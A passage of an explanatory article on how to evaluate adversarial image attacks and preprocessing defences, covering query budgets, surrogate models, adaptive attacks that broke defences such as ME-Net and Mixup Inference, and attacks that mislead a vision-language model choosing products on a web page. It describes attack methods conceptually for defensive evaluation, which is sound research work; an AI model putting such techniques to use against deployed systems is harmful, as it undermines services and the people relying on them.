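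The ranking can also depend on the query limit. Suppose that after 150 queries attack A has fooled the classifier on 55 images and attack B on only 30, but B does better at 1,000 queries. A is then the greater threat to a service that blocks users after 150 queries. Plotting success rate against the number of queries shows this reversal, which a single average would hide.

### Equal knowledge and equal effort

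A comparison can also be unfair because one attacker knows more than the other. Suya and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can query the target before the final attempt, how detailed the target's answers are, how much data the attackers have, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data. They also note which attacks use ready-made models. An attacker who downloads one ImageNet network to attack another benefits from the shared training data without having any of it.

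Their survey found no attacks designed for an attacker with plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target model's training data. They consider this perhaps the most realistic case, since anyone can collect similar pictures from the internet but few people can sample a company's private collection.

To show how much a surrogate can matter, researchers re-ran a comparison between Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, and ODS-RGF, which takes its search directions from surrogate gradients. They then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates as ODS-RGF. This hybrid first tries images computed on the surrogates and runs Square Attack only where those fail.

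| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with surrogates | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs fewer queries than plain Square Attack but over ten times as many as the hybrid. If the images left over for Square Attack took about as many queries as usual, the surrogates alone must have been enough to attack about 95% of the images successfully.

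Transfer attacks make no queries while they compute the perturbation, so a fair comparison has to give each attacker the same amount of computation. For example, in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the VT attack succeeded 68.6% of the time when averaging over 20 copies of each image. The older DI attack succeeded 65.4% of the time with one copy and 76.5% with 20.

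Comparing attacks after equal numbers of steps can also mislead. Suya and colleagues found that the MIDI-FGSM attack did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps but better in the same amount of time, because it ran nearly twice as fast. They recommend running each attack until its success rate stops rising. A real attacker can't easily tell when that happens, because success on the surrogates reaches 100% almost immediately, while success on the target may keep rising long afterwards.

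### Attacking the defence itself

Testing a defence requires an adaptive attack, one redesigned for that particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, yet the team's attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences. Most were no more robust than the same model without the defence.

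The team needed no new techniques. Some of the original testers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had left the preprocessing out of the attack, or optimised a quantity that could improve without bringing the image closer to a wrong label. Several defences also included adversarial training, but with attacks too weak to make the network much more robust.

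ME-Net, a preprocessing defence from 2019, shows how a test can look careful and still fail. It deletes a large random share of an image's pixels, estimates the missing values from the rest, and passes the result to a network trained on such reconstructions. Its designers tested it with a gradient attack, using BPDA to get past the reconstruction. When Tramèr and colleagues repeated that attack on CIFAR-10 with 200 steps and ε = 8/255, the defended network kept 35% accuracy and a version with adversarial training kept 50%, in line with the designers' results.

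The designers had restarted the attack several times, but each step still followed the gradient for a single random deletion, which could be useless against the next one. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at every step, and accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. The 32% was for ME-Net combined with adversarial training. The same type of network keeps 40% or more with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net had made it less robust.

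They then attacked the first network without any preprocessing and couldn't push its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining 15% therefore probably came from training on damaged pictures. Without this check, a tester might have credited the preprocessing.

Another of the thirteen defences, Mixup Inference, blends each image with several others and averages the network's outputs. An attack that ignored the defence left accuracy at 63.4%, and the designers' adaptive attack left it at about 57%. Such a small gap suggests that the adaptive attack was weak, because knowing the defence should help an attacker a lot. The designers' attack computed several complete perturbations and averaged them. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every gradient step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, almost the same as the 42.5% without Mixup Inference.

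### Why surviving query attacks isn't enough

ME-Net's designers also reported that it withstood one score-based and one decision-based attack, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that both attacks do poorly against randomised defences. A query attack may fail because noise hides the difference between two answers, the step size is too small, or it runs out of queries. In each case, images that fool the system can still exist within the perturbation budget, and someone with a surrogate model or more queries may find them.

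Query attacks are still a useful check on gradient attacks. If an attack without gradients does better than one with full access to them, the gradient attack isn't working properly. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, used Square Attack this way and took the results as evidence that the defence didn't merely hide its gradients. That reasoning depends on Square Attack being effective despite DiffPure's randomness.

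Zhao and colleagues later tested DiffPure with transfer attacks at ε = 16/255. The table compares DiffPure with another purifier, NRP. The PI attack follows surrogate gradients and tends to leave fine-grained noise, while the CDA attack uses a trained generator to produce smoother patterns.

| Attack | Success against NRP | Success against DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| PI | 93.3% | 20.4% |
| CDA | 3.9% | 62.0% |

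Testing only with PI would favour DiffPure, while testing only with CDA would favour NRP. Zhao and colleagues explain that DiffPure adds and removes fine noise, so smooth patterns pass through it, whereas NRP was trained on smooth patterns and handles fine noise badly.

Part of PI's 20.4% success rate against DiffPure isn't due to the attack, because DiffPure made the network mislabel 8.3% of the unaltered images. A basic gradient attack succeeded on every image despite bit-depth reduction, but on only 44–80% of images against three other convolutional networks, so the defended network was probably the surrogate. The success rates would probably be lower against a different network.

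### What a sound test includes

A test of a preprocessing defence should cover six things:

1. The whole pipeline. The tester sends ordinary image files through the real crop, resize, compression and defence, and judges the final label. If the system combines several random passes into one answer, the attacker should see that combined answer.
2. Unaware and aware attackers. The aware attacker needs an attack designed for this defence, including EOT if it is random, and time to tune it.
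3. Equal query counts. Repeated queries count towards the budget, and so do queries spent on tuning or on identifying the preprocessor. Failures count at the full budget.
4. Transfer attacks. These should include both fine and smooth perturbations, and surrogates that differ from the target.
5. Accuracy on clean images. A defence should beat simpler ones that cost the same accuracy, since blurring every picture heavily would also stop many attacks.
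6. Visibility on the same images. The useful number is the share of images that both keep a wrong label after the pipeline and look unaltered to people. Separate percentages, like those for ECLIPSE, can't provide it.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) meet several of these requirements in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. They placed defences in front of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. The model had to pick a requested product from a web page showing five. The attacker changed each pixel value in the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64 grey levels. The table shows how often the model still chose correctly on 60 attacked pages.

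| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| DC-4, a diffusion purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion with one fixed noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |

JPEG and DC-4 reduce accuracy on clean pages by the same amount, so DC-4's lead doesn't come simply from damaging the picture more. DC-4's 57.5% has a 95% interval from 45% to 70%, and a stronger attack could lower it further.

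The team continued the aware attack from 60 to 180 steps to see whether it had stopped improving, and tested whether accuracy ever rose as ε grew. A larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so if accuracy rises, the search must be failing.

They also found that tests can assume an unaware attacker knows unrealistically little. In a separate test with small perturbations, the attacks were designed to withstand JPEG qualities from 60 to 95, and accuracy stayed at 70.6% when the defence was a version of JPEG at quality 20. Adding one attack designed to withstand qualities down to 10 lowered accuracy to 58.5%.

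The study used gradients from the open model, so it doesn't show how many queries an attacker without gradient access would need. Two people could still recognise the products in the altered photographs, but they may still have noticed the change.

### Do results on older classifiers carry over?

Much of the evidence on query attacks and preprocessing comes from ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, which are about a decade old. Exact success rates don't carry over well to newer classifiers. In the 100-query test by Song and colleagues, MCGAttack succeeded on 82.6% of images against ResNet-50, 49.4% against ConvNeXt and 23.8% against Swin, a transformer. MCGAttack learns from surrogate models in advance, so part of the drop may come from surrogates that resemble ResNet-50 more closely than they resemble the other two.

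But the newer classifiers were not robust in general. Song and colleagues' own attack changes the scene instead of adding noise. A language model suggests edits, such as fog, a new background or a different material, and an image editor applies them. The attacker queries the classifier and combines the edits that bring the image closest to a wrong label. The attack succeeded on 94.1% of images against ResNet-50, 87.2% against ConvNeXt and 89.3% against Swin. The same language model, rather than a person, judged whether each edit looked plausible and kept the main object. The changes are also far larger than those in most attacks on pixel values.

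Current vision-language models answer in words, so a tester has to decide what counts as a wrong answer, and the part of the picture that matters depends on the question. When Lin and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B about writing in photographs, an attack that changed only the strokes of the letters succeeded on 64% of 50 images, while changing an equal area without text succeeded on 5% of 21 images. A mask around the most prominent object could miss the text entirely.

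Small perturbations still work on these models, at least with full access. At ε = 8/255, attacks cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy to 22.8% on 126 photographs, most of which it had read correctly before. Preprocessing also appears to have its usual effect. Lin and colleagues cite a test in which JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered an attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, and optimising the attack through JPEG raised it to 53.3%.

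Shrinking a photograph does little harm to a classifier that expects 224 × 224 pixels, but it can do a lot of harm to a model that has to read small text. Shrinking pictures to 256 × 256 for one purifier lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the text questions by 35.7 percentage points. Running almost the same purifier on full-size pictures, in overlapping tiles, lowered the score by 4.0 points.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open vision-language models on ordinary distortions in *VLM-RobustBench*, with no attacker. On one set of questions, a mild glass-like blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. The worst resampling and warping lowered scores by up to 34 points, but strong compression often had little effect. A defender therefore can't predict how much a preprocessor will lower a model's scores from how bad the picture looks,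 or from the preprocessor's effect on an older classifier.

Defences for older models don't automatically work on newer ones. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adversarial training of a standard vision-language model lowered accuracy both with and without an attack. Starting from an image encoder that was already robust worked better. But robustness to small perturbations may not help with unusual natural pictures. Jia and MaungMaung (2026) found in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* that robust versions of CLIP can be more vulnerable to such pictures than the ordinary model.

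The latest models also misread pictures that nobody has attacked. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles and traced 53% to perception. Misidentifying an object, a person or a role was one of the two most common single causes, at 20% of all failures. In one example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra misclassified a person as looking at the viewer all three times, although the eyes pointed left while the head faced forward. Such examples don't show how common these mistakes are.

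On other tasks these models do better than people. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about the relative positions of objects, compared with 87.2% for people, although the model and the people were given different sets of questions. None of these scores can replace an attack test, because ResNet-50 also labels most ordinary photographs correctly and is still easy to fool.
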